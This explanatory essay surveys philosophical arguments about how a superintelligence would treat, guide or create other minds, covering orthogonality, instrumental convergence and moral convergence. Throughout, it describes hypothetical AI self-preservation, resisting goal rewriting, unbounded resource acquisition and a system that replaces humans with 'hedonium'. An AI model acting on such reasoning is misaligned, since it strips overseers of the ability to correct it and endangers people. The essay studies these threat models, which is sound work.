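# Would a superintelligence create, guide or ignore other minds, and what would that mean for the long-run future?

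## What would it mean for a superintelligence to create or guide other minds?

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. None exists yet, but philosophers have been writing for about two decades about what one would do, and some of that work concerns other minds. A superintelligence might help weaker beings, tolerate them, use them as raw material or ignore them. It might also create new minds. Its choice would greatly affect how good the long-run future is, because once free to act, it could gain most of the power there is and keep it for a very long time.

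In *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2006) described superintelligent machines as having "general intellectual capabilities far outstripping those of humans". Other definitions differ mainly in how capable the machine must be. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, quoted in Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*, describes a machine that surpasses people "in every way". Google DeepMind compares it with whole teams of specialists, according to Mediafax's *De la inteligența artificială generală la „superinteligență”*. A program that beats every grandmaster but can only play chess meets none of these definitions, while one that far outdid the best chess players, chemists, barristers and diplomats would qualify.

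A single machine that can do whatever it wants is only one possible form of superintelligence. Vinding points out in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* that AI dominance could mean software in charge, or emulated human brains, or humans who have upgraded themselves until their intelligence is mostly artificial. Power also comes in degrees. He says an elected government is mostly in power, and even North Korea's government falls well short of absolute power. The arguments about other minds are easiest to state for one unopposed system, but several superintelligences with different goals could each treat the same weak mind differently.

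### Goals, minds and the long run

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve another goal. If someone saves up to sail round the world, the voyage is a final goal and the money is an instrumental one. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) describes final goals as an agent's reason for being and says the agent tailors everything else it does to them.

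An artificial agent's final goals could be very odd. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagines systems whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi, maximise the number of paperclips, or count the grains of sand on Boracay. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Instrumental goals are more uniform. Bostrom remarks that nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, yet many people share that goal because failing to do it causes trouble for much else they want.

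A moral patient is a being whose welfare or interests matter morally for its own sake. Most people would count a dog as one, but not a dishwasher. Whether any machine is a moral patient is an open question, and it is separate from whether machines are dangerous. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* discusses harm to "humans and other morally relevant beings" separately from the moral status of the machines themselves.

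A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware. The clearest example is an emulation, a human brain scanned in enough detail to run as software. Bostrom thinks that such a mind might inherit the motives of the person it came from, though the copying or later upgrades could corrupt them. It is harder to tell whether present AI systems are digital minds. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) guesses that the number and sophistication of digital minds may be doubling about once a year, which assumes a lot about which systems have minds. A digital mind also isn't necessarily a moral patient, since a program could reason well and have little or no welfare. Bostrom nonetheless says on his website that it is urgent to work out the terms on which people and AIs with moral status could live together.

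Lock-in is a state in which nobody can change the values or institutions that steer civilisation any more. Bostrom's 2024 draft gives the example of a permanent global regime that uses AI to censor dissent automatically and lie detectors to discourage dissenting thoughts. People might not notice when lock-in begins. Bostrom compares it to a supertanker losing its engine, which may be the decisive moment even though the ship stops much later. Vinding adds that lock-in does not require a sudden leap in AI and could also happen while growth is slow.

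A trajectory change is a lasting change in how good the future is, separate from whether civilisation survives. If two civilisations both last a billion years and differ only in that one decided early on to protect its digital minds from abuse and the other never did, that early decision is a trajectory change. Lock-in is one way such a change, good or bad, can last.

### Who the other minds could be

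Humans are the usual example of other minds, and animals are the group people most often forget. Digital minds are unusual because a superintelligence could decide how many of them exist.

Extraterrestrials are the least certain case. Bostrom argues that if the universe is infinite and much the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many civilisations, but he thinks it arguably unlikely that the part we can observe contains any besides ours. Most aliens would then be out of physical reach of anything built on Earth. Some might also be far more powerful than a superintelligence from Earth, as might the "cosmic host", Bostrom's name for whatever entities' preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale of existence.

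### Three attitudes, and malice

Altruism means giving the good of others some weight, large or small, as a final goal, and indifference means giving it none. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives a well-known example of indifference, which is retold in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Somebody asks an AI agent to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and the agent turns the solar system into computing hardware to work on the problem. The agent doesn't hate people, but they live on, and are made of, material it can use. Prudence means treating others well because it serves one's own goals, like a shopkeeper who is honest because cheating would lose customers.

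Prudence and indifference overlap, and a little notation helps to show where. Suppose that a system ranks outcomes by the sum

G + *w*W

where W is how well other minds fare, G is how far the outcome serves everything else the system wants, and *w* is the weight that it gives to the others. An altruist has *w* above zero. An indifferent system has *w* at zero. Prudence requires no particular *w*: it comes in wherever raising W also happens to raise G, so that looking after the others pays. A purely prudent system is therefore indifferent in its final goals, and it behaves well because the others have something it needs or could make trouble for it. Malice is a fourth attitude because it puts *w* below zero, so that a malicious system would pay to make others worse off, which an indifferent one has no reason to do for its own sake.

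The notation doesn't specify what counts toward W. An altruist might count pleasure, getting what one wants, or something no human has thought of. A powerful altruist with a strange idea of other people's good could treat them in alarming ways.

### Four things it might do

A superintelligence leaves other minds alone if it has nothing to do with them. It spares them if it has a use for the planet they live on but gives up that use. The system can spare them with one decision and then forget they exist.

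Guiding covers teaching, protecting and governing. It changes what existing minds know, risk or may do, and it takes continued attention. Bostrom gives the example of two countries at war that both wish for an arbitrator strong enough to end the fighting. He also warns that third parties who meddle clumsily do harm and can be dragged into the conflict. Stewardship, which means looking after other minds or their world over a long time without being one of them, usually combines guiding with sparing.

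A superintelligence that creates new minds can decide in advance what they will want, a power it lacks when it guides existing ones. But guiding can also involve a fair amount of creating, because a superintelligence that governs a population for a thousand years will affect which people are born and what they grow up to value.

Any of the attitudes can go with any of the acts:

| | Leaves them alone | Spares them at some cost | Guides them | Creates them |
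|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Altruism** | Keeps away from a young civilisation so that it can develop by itself | Forgoes the sunlight that falls on Earth, for the sake of those who live there | Teaches a civilisation medicine and stops its wars | Makes digital minds so that they can enjoy their lives |
| **Indifference** | Never visits an inhabited moon that holds nothing useful | Wants coastlines intact for their own sake and leaves the metal under them; the fishing villages survive too | Manages a population as a farmer manages a herd, with an eye only to output | Runs simulated people to predict a market |
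| **Prudence** | Stays out of a region that a stronger power protects | Leaves people their planet, in case it is itself in a simulation and someone is testing it | Trains human technicians and pays them well, because it needs the power stations to run | Builds assistant minds and treats them decently, because contented assistants work better |

Some of these are more plausible than they look. Bostrom's 2012 paper lists extra "simulated (virtual) lives and civilizations" among the things a superintelligence could do with spare computing power, and notes that it might take seriously the possibility that it is living in another superintelligence's simulation. The market forecaster simulates people only to make its forecast. If they are detailed enough to be moral patients, it has created a great many of them without considering how their lives go.

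### Acts and motives

Each column lists different motives for the same act, so an act does not reveal its motive. Bostrom's discussion of powerful beings that hold back gives an example. On some religious views, God could intervene anywhere but sometimes refrains, to leave room for human free will. The operator of a simulation might refrain because interfering would defeat the simulation's purpose. People inside either world would see the same lack of intervention.

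A system might also be kind out of either altruism or prudence. Suppose that sparing a planet sets back a system's other goals by *c*. An altruist that gives weight *w* to others' welfare spares the planet if *w* times the gain in welfare exceeds *c*. A prudent system spares it if it expects the resulting labour, trade or safety to advance its goals by more than *c*. The inhabitants can work out that one of these conditions holds, but it matters to them which one, because a prudent system's reason to spare them can disappear suddenly. Bostrom describes a system that wants only digits of pi and finds at first that promoting human welfare is the best way to get them. Once it expects more digits from destroying humanity than from cooperating, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". Altruism doesn't guarantee the inhabitants' safety either if *w* is small and *c* is large.

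Even a strong motive does not determine what a superintelligence would do. Bostrom imagines parents who hope that their child will take over the family farm, and who could legally inject a serum that guarantees it. They might decline out of respect for the child's autonomy, while still hoping, but equally loving parents might use it. An altruistic superintelligence would face the same kind of choice about whether to steer whole civilisations. It would also have to decide whether the good of others includes that of beings who do not exist yet. Depending on the answer, it might create trillions of minds or none.

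Motives can also change, and something an agent first does out of prudence may become a goal in itself. Bostrom expects most agents to protect their final goals, since an agent that loses a goal is less likely to achieve it, but he lists exceptions. An agent that nobody trusts may miss out on good deals, so it might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let others check that it has done so. He also mentions people who decide to have a child without caring much for children, but foresee that they will come to value the child for its own sake.

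### What there is to go on

By late 2026, the claim that no superintelligence exists needs some defending. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and its model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. According to Understanding AI, the proof is 17 million lines long and written in a language that computers can verify, and independent mathematicians checked it with several programs and found every step valid. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reported Elon Musk's claim that superintelligence had arrived. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that it was a strange superintelligence that still could not drive a car as a 17-year-old can. People replying to him pointed out that driverless cars already carry paying passengers, which weakens his example.

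Marcus (2026) gives a better reason to doubt Musk in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, stressing that an exceptionally talented mathematician guided the work over a period of months. The definition also requires superiority in virtually all domains. Even Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, who says that superintelligence "is arriving", sees hurdles before AI outperforms the best humans everywhere, and Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...'* quotes him on "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want laboratories to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards before each step up, as Constantin (2026) reported on 30 November in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The dispute over the word could go on for years because there is no agreed threshold.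 Nobody, though, has watched a system that meets the definition deal freely with weaker minds.

We have only arguments, analogies and some weak data to go on. Most of the arguments follow one of three routes that Bostrom set out in 2012. If the designers manage to give a system a particular goal, we can expect it to pursue that goal. If the system began as a copy of a human brain, it may keep some human motives. If neither applies, we can ask what almost any goal would require, such as resources and staying in existence. This third route needs the least information but also gives the least detail. Bostrom concedes that it lets us predict that a superintelligence would seek such things, but not how it would go about getting them. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that his later work rests on assumptions about the motives of advanced AI that need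 better support.

In a separate essay, Vinding argues that the common comparison between a superintelligence's relation to humans and humans' relation to chimpanzees is false in many ways. His reason is that humans have symbolic language and a working science of physics while chimpanzees have neither, and a species can go from having none of these to having some only once. If he is right, a superintelligence could explain a great deal to us that we cannot explain to a chimpanzee, and teaching us would be a more serious option than the comparison suggests.

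The data come from present AI systems, which researchers can question. The LessWrong post says a follow-up will cover current language models' attitudes to the issues Bostrom raises. Such tests record what systems much weaker than a superintelligence say or do while people still control them. Under those conditions, a system that wanted only to compute digits of pi would have good reason to give kind answers.

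## Does greater intelligence bring concern for others?

According to the orthogonality thesis, greater intelligence need not bring concern for others. In Bostrom's wording, intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so that "more or less" any pairing is possible in principle. A brilliant system could therefore give the welfare of others any weight *w*, from none at all to a great deal. Many people expect *w* to rise with intelligence, so that a very intelligent machine would be kind, or would at least see that filling a planet with paperclips is pointless.

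### The thesis and its grounds

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. His "more or less" allows for a few exceptions. A system with very little intelligence may lack the memory for complicated goals. A goal must also be connected to the system's decision-making, which takes some processing power. And a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. None of these exceptions rules out an intelligent system that is indifferent to everyone.

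He argues that humans are a poor sample of possible minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, yet their brains were nearly identical. Even an alien that had evolved would probably care about things like food, injury or offspring, but a programmed mind need not. He also argues that a search for good plans works the same way whatever the plans are for. For example, someone who can find the cheapest way to ship grain into a famine region could use the same skill to remove grain from it.

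Bostrom's orthogonality thesis gets some support from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. If he was right, a superintelligence could learn everything about suffering and still have no wish to prevent it. Bostrom doesn't rely on Hume's view, though. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or it might become extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. It might even have nothing that corresponds to a belief or a desire, and still steer the world efficiently towards some outcome.

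Bostrom also thinks the thesis could be true even if there are objective moral facts, including facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain as most people do, except that he doesn't mind pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a pinprick on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom doesn't dispute that, but points out that the man could still be superb at planning, which is all Bostrom means by intelligence. Likewise, an agent could plan superbly but lack some other faculty it would need to understand the moral facts.

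The more narrowly Bostrom defines intelligence, the easier his orthogonality thesis is to defend. But the thesis may then apply less well to a superintelligence, which is supposed to outdo humans in virtually all domains, possibly including moral understanding.

### Possible goals and likely goals

The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how common each will be. It could therefore be true whether almost every superintelligence anyone builds is benevolent or almost none is. An argument that benevolence is unlikely needs a further premise about how goals arise.

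*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people often overlook the difference between the goals a superintelligence could have and those it is likely to have. It criticises the researcher Stuart Armstrong for arguing only against the extreme view that all superintelligences designed by humans would end up with one of a small set of goals. Armstrong shows that anyone who holds this view must believe that, for some goal, a superintelligence with that goal could exist and a being with that goal could build a superintelligence, but the being could not build one that shared its goal. Someone who only thinks that a superintelligence would probably be kind doesn't have to believe anything so odd.

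Some defenders of the thesis agree that likelihood is a separate matter. *Orthogonality*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, says that any method of growing AIs makes some preferences easier to instil than others. It also says that current training uses gradient descent, which adjusts a network's internal numbers in many small steps, and that this favours complex, weird and unintended preferences. In 2012, Bostrom instead thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with human-like values.

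The philosopher Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, draws a premise from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximize a reward that someone else specifies. Most advanced AI systems are partly trained this way. Such training makes systems excellent at earning very different rewards, including badly chosen ones. For instance, game-playing programs have learned to move in circles indefinitely to collect points instead of playing as the designers intended. If the reward fixes the final goal, goals and skill vary independently in practice as well as in principle.

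The argument depends heavily on that "if", since a system might come to want something that merely correlated with the reward during training. Dung also points out that nobody knows whether training on an arbitrary reward could produce broad competence in the real world, and that the final goal would be harder to predict in a system that learned some other way. Still, the evidence is against the idea that competence automatically brings kindness, though designers who knew how to reward kindness might be able to produce it.

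### If there are moral truths

Automatic benevolence would be more plausible if ethics were something that a clever mind discovers, as it discovers prime numbers. The argument needs three premises:

1. There are moral truths, and they give weight to the welfare of others.
2. A superintelligence would find them.
3. Knowing them would move it to act on them.

The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls the required combination of views the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He remarks that if these views were true, we would live in a very benign universe, whose laws guarantee that any sufficiently intelligent arrangement of matter strives towards the good. He is sceptical but gives this a nonzero probability.

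There may be no objective moral truths. On a simple subjectivist view, what counts as better depends on somebody's preferences, and a superintelligence may prefer paperclips. If there are objective moral truths, they may not require concern for others' welfare. In one of Häggström's examples, the true morality consists of the Ten Commandments. A superintelligence that obeyed them would refrain from murder and theft, but it might otherwise do nothing to help anyone.

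Even if it is objectively true that the welfare of others matters, a superintelligence could fail to recognize it. The ability to master calculus shows that a mind can know truths no instrument detects, but not that it will learn moral ones. Mathematics helps with nearly every plan, and mathematical mistakes can make a plan fail. But an AI that only wants to make paperclips would make just as many with false moral beliefs, so its work would never expose the error.

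A superintelligence might also discover moral truths without being moved to act on them. Internalists in ethics hold that sincerely judging that one ought to do something always brings some motivation to do it, and externalists deny this. Dung argues that even strong internalism wouldn't protect us. Internalists can accept that a professor of moral philosophy could give excellent ethical advice and feel no motivation to follow it. They would say that she isn't making a genuine moral judgement when she uses the word "ought". Similarly, a superintelligence could write the best ethics papers in the world and still kill everyone to make paperclips, and internalism would imply only that it had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

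Many internalists hold the weaker view that moral judgement motivates people who are, for example, psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither. They also allow that other motives can outweigh this motivation, in which case *w* would be above zero but still too small to save anyone.

Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are, accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both, but Dung expects realists to favour externalism, which would make the share smaller. A poll can't settle the matter, but the argument depends on a combination of views that most specialists don't hold.

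The philosopher Peter Railton, drawing partly on the cognitive deficits of psychopaths, suggests that learning to respond properly to evidence and to the ethical features of a situation depend on each other, so a system could hardly learn one without the other. Dung replies that understanding morality is different from being motivated by it. That reply works if by "responding" Railton means only understanding. If he also means caring, he is making the kind of claim the debate needs, one about how goals arise, though his evidence comes from humans and may not apply to machines.

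### Can a mind reason its way to better goals?

Followers of Immanuel Kant reject Hume's view. *What might superintelligences value?*, a post on Oxford University Press's blog, attributes to them the view that some things are worth wanting and others aren't, so the desires of rational beings would converge as they learn more. A reader objects in the comments that this misreads Kant. The reader argues that Kant's basic principle, the categorical imperative, is a formal rule that every agent presupposes in acting, and that it doesn't direct anyone to a particular end. If the reader is right, we can conclude much less about what a Kantian machine would want.

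Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, calls Christine Korsgaard perhaps the best defender of the formal view, which holds that simply being an agent that seeks a consistent policy for acting makes one ethical. Allan Gibbard replied that there could be a thoroughly coherent Caligula who seeks to maximise suffering. An Oxford University Press post adds that a machine could be very good at getting what it wants without being a rational agent in Kant's sense.

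Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, distinguish two senses of "intelligence". Instrumental intelligence is the ability to find means to a given goal. General intelligence is the broad human kind, which includes asking whether the goal is any good. They accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence. But the usual argument that AI could wipe out humanity also depends on a machine escaping human control, and they think that takes general intelligence. A chess program that knows nothing beyond the board is no threat. To become one, it would have to start thinking about electricity supplies, its opponents' minds and its own survival, and they see no reason why it would then stop short of asking whether winning at chess is worth all this.

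Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. Critics of its makers suppose that it could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, but could not think that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary.

Häggström answers that the program could entertain every thought on their list but might not believe them. Greater intelligence makes a mind less likely to believe falsehoods, such as that the moon is green cheese. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, then "killing all humans has negative utility" is also false whenever the killing doesn't reduce the number of wins. If the phrase means less pleasure in the world, the program can agree with the sentence without changing its behavior, because its goal is to win at Go.

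An AI that reflects on its goals also needs a standard to judge them by. A paperclip maker considering whether to protect ecosystems instead would choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, and in most situations that means keeping its current one. Häggström describes an exception in which a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip in sight unless the paperclip maker adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and offers to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The paperclip maker then changes its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

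But people do revise their goals, and sometimes they seem to improve them. Häggström thinks we try out different final goals because we are confused about what ours are, if we have any. Dung suggests that a machine's final goal may be more like our drive to breathe, which nobody revises. Either could be right, but neither has shown that machines will be less confused about their goals than we are. Häggström also admits that his defence is partly circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal such as making paperclips, which is part of the theory under dispute. Müller and Cannon therefore seem right that a superintelligence could question its goals, but they don't supply a standard that would make this questioning lead to kindness.

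### Petersen's standard

Petersen does try to supply one. He starts by noting that even "maximise paperclips" is a vague goal. It doesn't specify whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that will never hold paper because all the paper and people have been turned into clips. Nobody could write down every answer in advance, so the system has to learn what its goal is. But it seems impossible to learn a final goal. If the system has a reason to correct the goal, that reason comes from a deeper goal it already had. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and it has learned nothing.

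Petersen's solution is coherence, which means making beliefs and half-formed aims fit together as well as possible, with all of them open to revision. He thinks coherence is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to count as a goal. An agent also has to be coherent over time. Suppose a woman doesn't care about pain she will feel on future Tuesdays. She would book a painful operation for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic, knowing that on the day she will be horrified and cancel. The philosopher Sharon Street imagines her hiring thugs to drag her there. Her present self is working against her future self, whereas a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves.

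Programs can copy and split themselves, so for software the distinction between a future self and somebody else is unclear. Petersen infers that a superintelligence would see its successors as carrying on its purposes, and itself as carrying on those of its predecessors, including its human designers. If told to make paperclips, it would therefore interpret the word as its designers meant it and make useful ones. The designers' goals are not sharply separate from other people's either, so the system would end up looking for coherence among the goals of all creatures. Petersen says that this plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

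Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%, since several plausible steps all have to hold. He also concedes that the argument doesn't apply to a system whose goal is simple enough to specify exactly. Skeptics of the appeal to coherence have reason to find the step from the system's goals to its designers' goals the weakest. A woman whose parents raised her to be a nun can understand their purpose and become a dentist without being incoherent. Gibbard's Caligula could likewise take account of everyone's goals in a coherent plan to frustrate them. Training might also give a system a complicated goal without the system reasoning about it. In *Machines learning values* (2020), Petersen still considers it an unsolved problem how any intelligent system could learn its final values.

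### Other cracks in the theory

Häggström defends the standard view against Müller and Cannon, but he had earlier challenged it himself. His *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* tests the orthogonality thesis together with instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek some of the same means. One of its four challenges is moral realism. Another concerns goals that refer to the agent's own mind, such as the wish to be stupid. Bostrom's qualifier "more or less" already allows for such cases, which have little to do with how an agent treats others.

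A third challenge, from the physicist Max Tegmark, is that an agent's goals may stop making sense as its picture of the world improves. A machine whose goal is to save souls might find that nothing in physics corresponds to the word "soul". It would have to revise its goal, but there is no obvious reason why the revision should favour kindness. The remaining challenge is that human motives are messy and may not contain any clear final goals. That could matter a lot for a superintelligence that began as a copy of a human brain, which could inherit spite as easily as kindness.

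Häggström considers the criticisms "far from conclusive". Philosophical Disquisitions' interview with him, *Haggstrom on AI motivations and risk* (2019), also covers problems with the distinction between instrumental and final goals, which Petersen challenges too.

In 2021 Häggström described an agent's goal as a point that may move through the space of possible goals as the agent reflects, a picture he credits to Armstrong. The point could come to rest almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis holds, but in only one place if the Tall Order holds. There might also be a handful of resting places, in which case designers would have some choice and would need to start the system close enough to a good one.

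### Would different minds end up in the same place?

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill doubt that, even among humans, most people with power would come to agree on what makes the future good. The agreement would have to be widespread and accurate, and it would have to motivate people to do good, whatever that turns out to be. Someone who helps the poor but wouldn't change course on learning that something else was better wouldn't meet the last condition.

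People already agree on the value of many things, such as health, wealth and autonomy. But these help with almost any aim, so the agreement may not last once technology lets each person pursue exactly what they value for its own sake. For example, a life optimised for pleasure might become undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences, which someone who values satisfied preferences would consider a waste. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare people to walkers who set out from the same spot and are still close together after 10 metres, whichever way they went, but may be far apart after 100 miles.

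Past moral progress offers little reassurance, according to the Forethought essay, because modern people would approve of modern values whether or not those values had improved. The essay also gives little reason to expect that the very rich will turn to doing good once they run out of things to buy for themselves. It puts billionaires' giving at around $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what their fortunes could earn. Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes, but people might still ignore their advice about ethics.

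The two men's main argument is a dilemma. If there are objective moral truths, careful thinkers are more likely to agree on them, but those truths may well seem weird, even alien, to most people, who may not want to act on them. If moral beliefs always motivate action, people may prefer not to acquire them. If there are no such truths, morality is closer to what each person already wants, so different people have little reason to agree. Even two people who think only pleasure matters would have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently.

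A single superintelligence in charge wouldn't need anyone else's agreement, but to act well it would still have to be right about morality and care about it. Vanity and family loyalty might not bias it as they bias us, but it would have goals to protect. If it expected moral knowledge to change those goals, it would have a reason to avoid moral inquiry, much as some people avoid lectures about charity. But it couldn't always predict where an inquiry would lead, so avoidance wouldn't fully protect its goals.

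Moorhouse and MacAskill are also asking about a very demanding target, a future that achieves most of the value it could, and they think small moral errors can forfeit much of that value. A superintelligence could fall well short of this target and still treat weaker minds decently. Their argument therefore gives less reason to doubt that different minds would agree on not torturing anyone.

### A morality that would replace us

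Suppose that the Tall Order holds and that the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, on which only the total of pleasure minus suffering counts. As Häggström recounts, Bostrom considered this case in his 2014 book. Morally, a superintelligence should then turn as much matter as it can into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that yields the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are far from that arrangement, so we would all die.

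Some invented numbers show how concern for others can have this result. Suppose the matter in one person's body supports one unit of welfare a year as it is and would support a thousand as hedonium. If W is the sum of welfare, replacing the person raises it by 999 units a year. If W is how far existing beings get what they want, replacing someone who wants to live lowers it. Both are forms of altruism, so asking whether a superintelligence would be altruistic leaves open which form it would have.

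Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction, perhaps of a kind that harms no human, would be the ethically best outcome, though they don't advocate it. Dung allows that if extinction were morally good, we probably ought not to resist it. According to the Oxford University Press post, trying to build a friendly machine could leave us worse off than if nobody had tried. To benefit us reliably, the machine would have to understand from the inside what it is to have goals and relationships that can go well or badly, so it would have to be a rational agent. But if rational agents converge on values in which humans don't figure, it might reluctantly set us aside.

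As a compromise, Bostrom suggests turning almost the whole accessible universe into hedonium but keeping one small preserve, say the Milky Way, where humans and other animals could flourish for billions of years. By his count, that would leave a hundred billion galaxies for pleasure, so the utilitarian would give up about one part in a hundred billion. Most people would consider that a small loss. But the designers can insist on the preserve only if they get to choose the machine's values. If knowing the moral truth is enough to motivate a superintelligence, they have no say, and it would turn the Milky Way into hedonium too.

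## Would a superintelligence's own needs ever be met?

A superintelligence might be generous without caring much about anyone. People who have eaten enough often give their leftovers to somebody they hardly know. A hopeful argument is that a superintelligence would likewise soon have everything it needed and could then spend whatever remained on others. The argument works only if something remains and the machine prefers giving it away to keeping it.

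### Why most goals call for more

People who doubt that a superintelligence would leave any resources unused usually point to instrumental convergence, the idea that most goals call for some of the same means, including resources. Bostrom credits the idea to two 2008 papers by Stephen Omohundro, who argued that advanced AI systems are likely to have "basic drives", tendencies they will show unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that a machine might feel and resist. He thinks a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would help it achieve its goals.

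A superintelligence's clearest need is to stay in existence. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Tarsney (2025) borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A robot whose goal is to have coffee delivered later has a reason to survive even if it doesn't value its own life, because the delivery is more likely if the robot still exists. Software may not need to keep one particular body to survive. A program that can copy itself loses little when one copy stops, as long as the others have the same goals.

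For that reason, Bostrom thinks an agent has an even more basic reason to protect its goals than to survive. Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author dispute this in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. They argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals, roughly because an agent that has dropped a goal isn't neglecting anything it still wants. They may be right about what rationality requires, but a machine deciding today whether to let someone rewrite it tomorrow still has its old goal, and by that goal the rewriting looks bad.

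Resources matter most for the hopeful argument. Bostrom calls it "entirely unwarranted" to suppose that a machine with nobody to impress would stop gathering them early, although he thinks status explains much of why people gather far more than they need to live on. Advanced technology could turn matter and energy into nearly anything, including faster computers, backup copies, defences and new minds, and would make both very easy to get. A superintelligence could build one spacecraft that lands somewhere, copies itself and sends the copies on. That single launch could eventually bring in a large part of the observable universe, if nobody else lives there, so even a slight use for the extra matter would justify it. Caring less about the distant future wouldn't prevent the expansion either. The machine would discount what a probe launched in a hundred million years would bring in, but it would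 discount the resources needed to launch it by the same factor.

Bostrom does list exceptions. Expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that can't easily travel through space, or for a latecomer whose rivals already hold every galaxy. More intelligence isn't always useful either. For example, the sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

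### From useful to likely

We never try to get many of the things that would be useful to us. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's definition moves from the claim that certain things are useful to the claim that agents are likely to pursue them. Predictions of catastrophe require a stronger claim, that agents would pursue these things so far that humanity permanently lost control. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

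The comparison is reassuring only about machines that have other values of this kind. An indifferent machine would have no scruples to weigh against the money. Thorstad replies that somebody still has to show that machines would turn out this badly. A system that valued green tea slightly too highly would have a goal its makers didn't want, but it would threaten no one. To be dangerous, a system would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humans, or value something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighed that harm.

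Russell imagines a machine with the goal of curing cancer as fast as possible that gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. When Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an older language model from OpenAI, it refused on moral grounds. This shows that a system can consider more than the literal wording of a goal, but it is weak evidence about what a system would do with real power, since the model gave up nothing by refusing in conversation.

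In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) tests the thesis with decision theory. He imagines a superintelligence, Sia, and supposes that we know nothing about her desires, so we treat them as a random draw from all possible desires. Each way the world could go gets a score for how much Sia would like it. We don't expect any world to score higher than another, and learning one score doesn't help us predict the others. If Sia then faces a single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either, even if one would make her enormously wealthy.

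Gallow finds three biases in Sia's choices. When there are several options, she is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. An act that could lead to many different worlds gets the average of their scores, which is seldom the highest score among her options. She also tends to keep her current desires, at least in many simple cases. And she favours acts that leave her more choices later. If she can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and so on for many days, she will probably wait, because she would take today's prize only if she preferred it to all the later ones.

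None of this is a bias towards survival or wealth. In one of Gallow's games, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and if she survives, she gets the same choice again. Playing leaves more choices open, so she is likely to play. Gallow also warns that something can be more likely than its alternatives and still be very unlikely. For example, people picking a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone says either.

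Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, objects that it makes little sense to say an act raises the chance of reaching a goal without naming the alternative. Acquiring extreme resources instead of none would help with almost any goal, but machines will seldom face that choice. It would be more alarming if they acquired extreme resources instead of moderate ones, but that helps with only some goals. Sharadin gives the example of wanting to buy a stick of gum right now at the corner shop, where a million dollars would make him no more likely to succeed than one dollar. He adds that a basic income for machines would keep them from having to choose between everything and nothing, and that a threat this could remove is hardly the one Bostrom described.

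### What the critics leave standing

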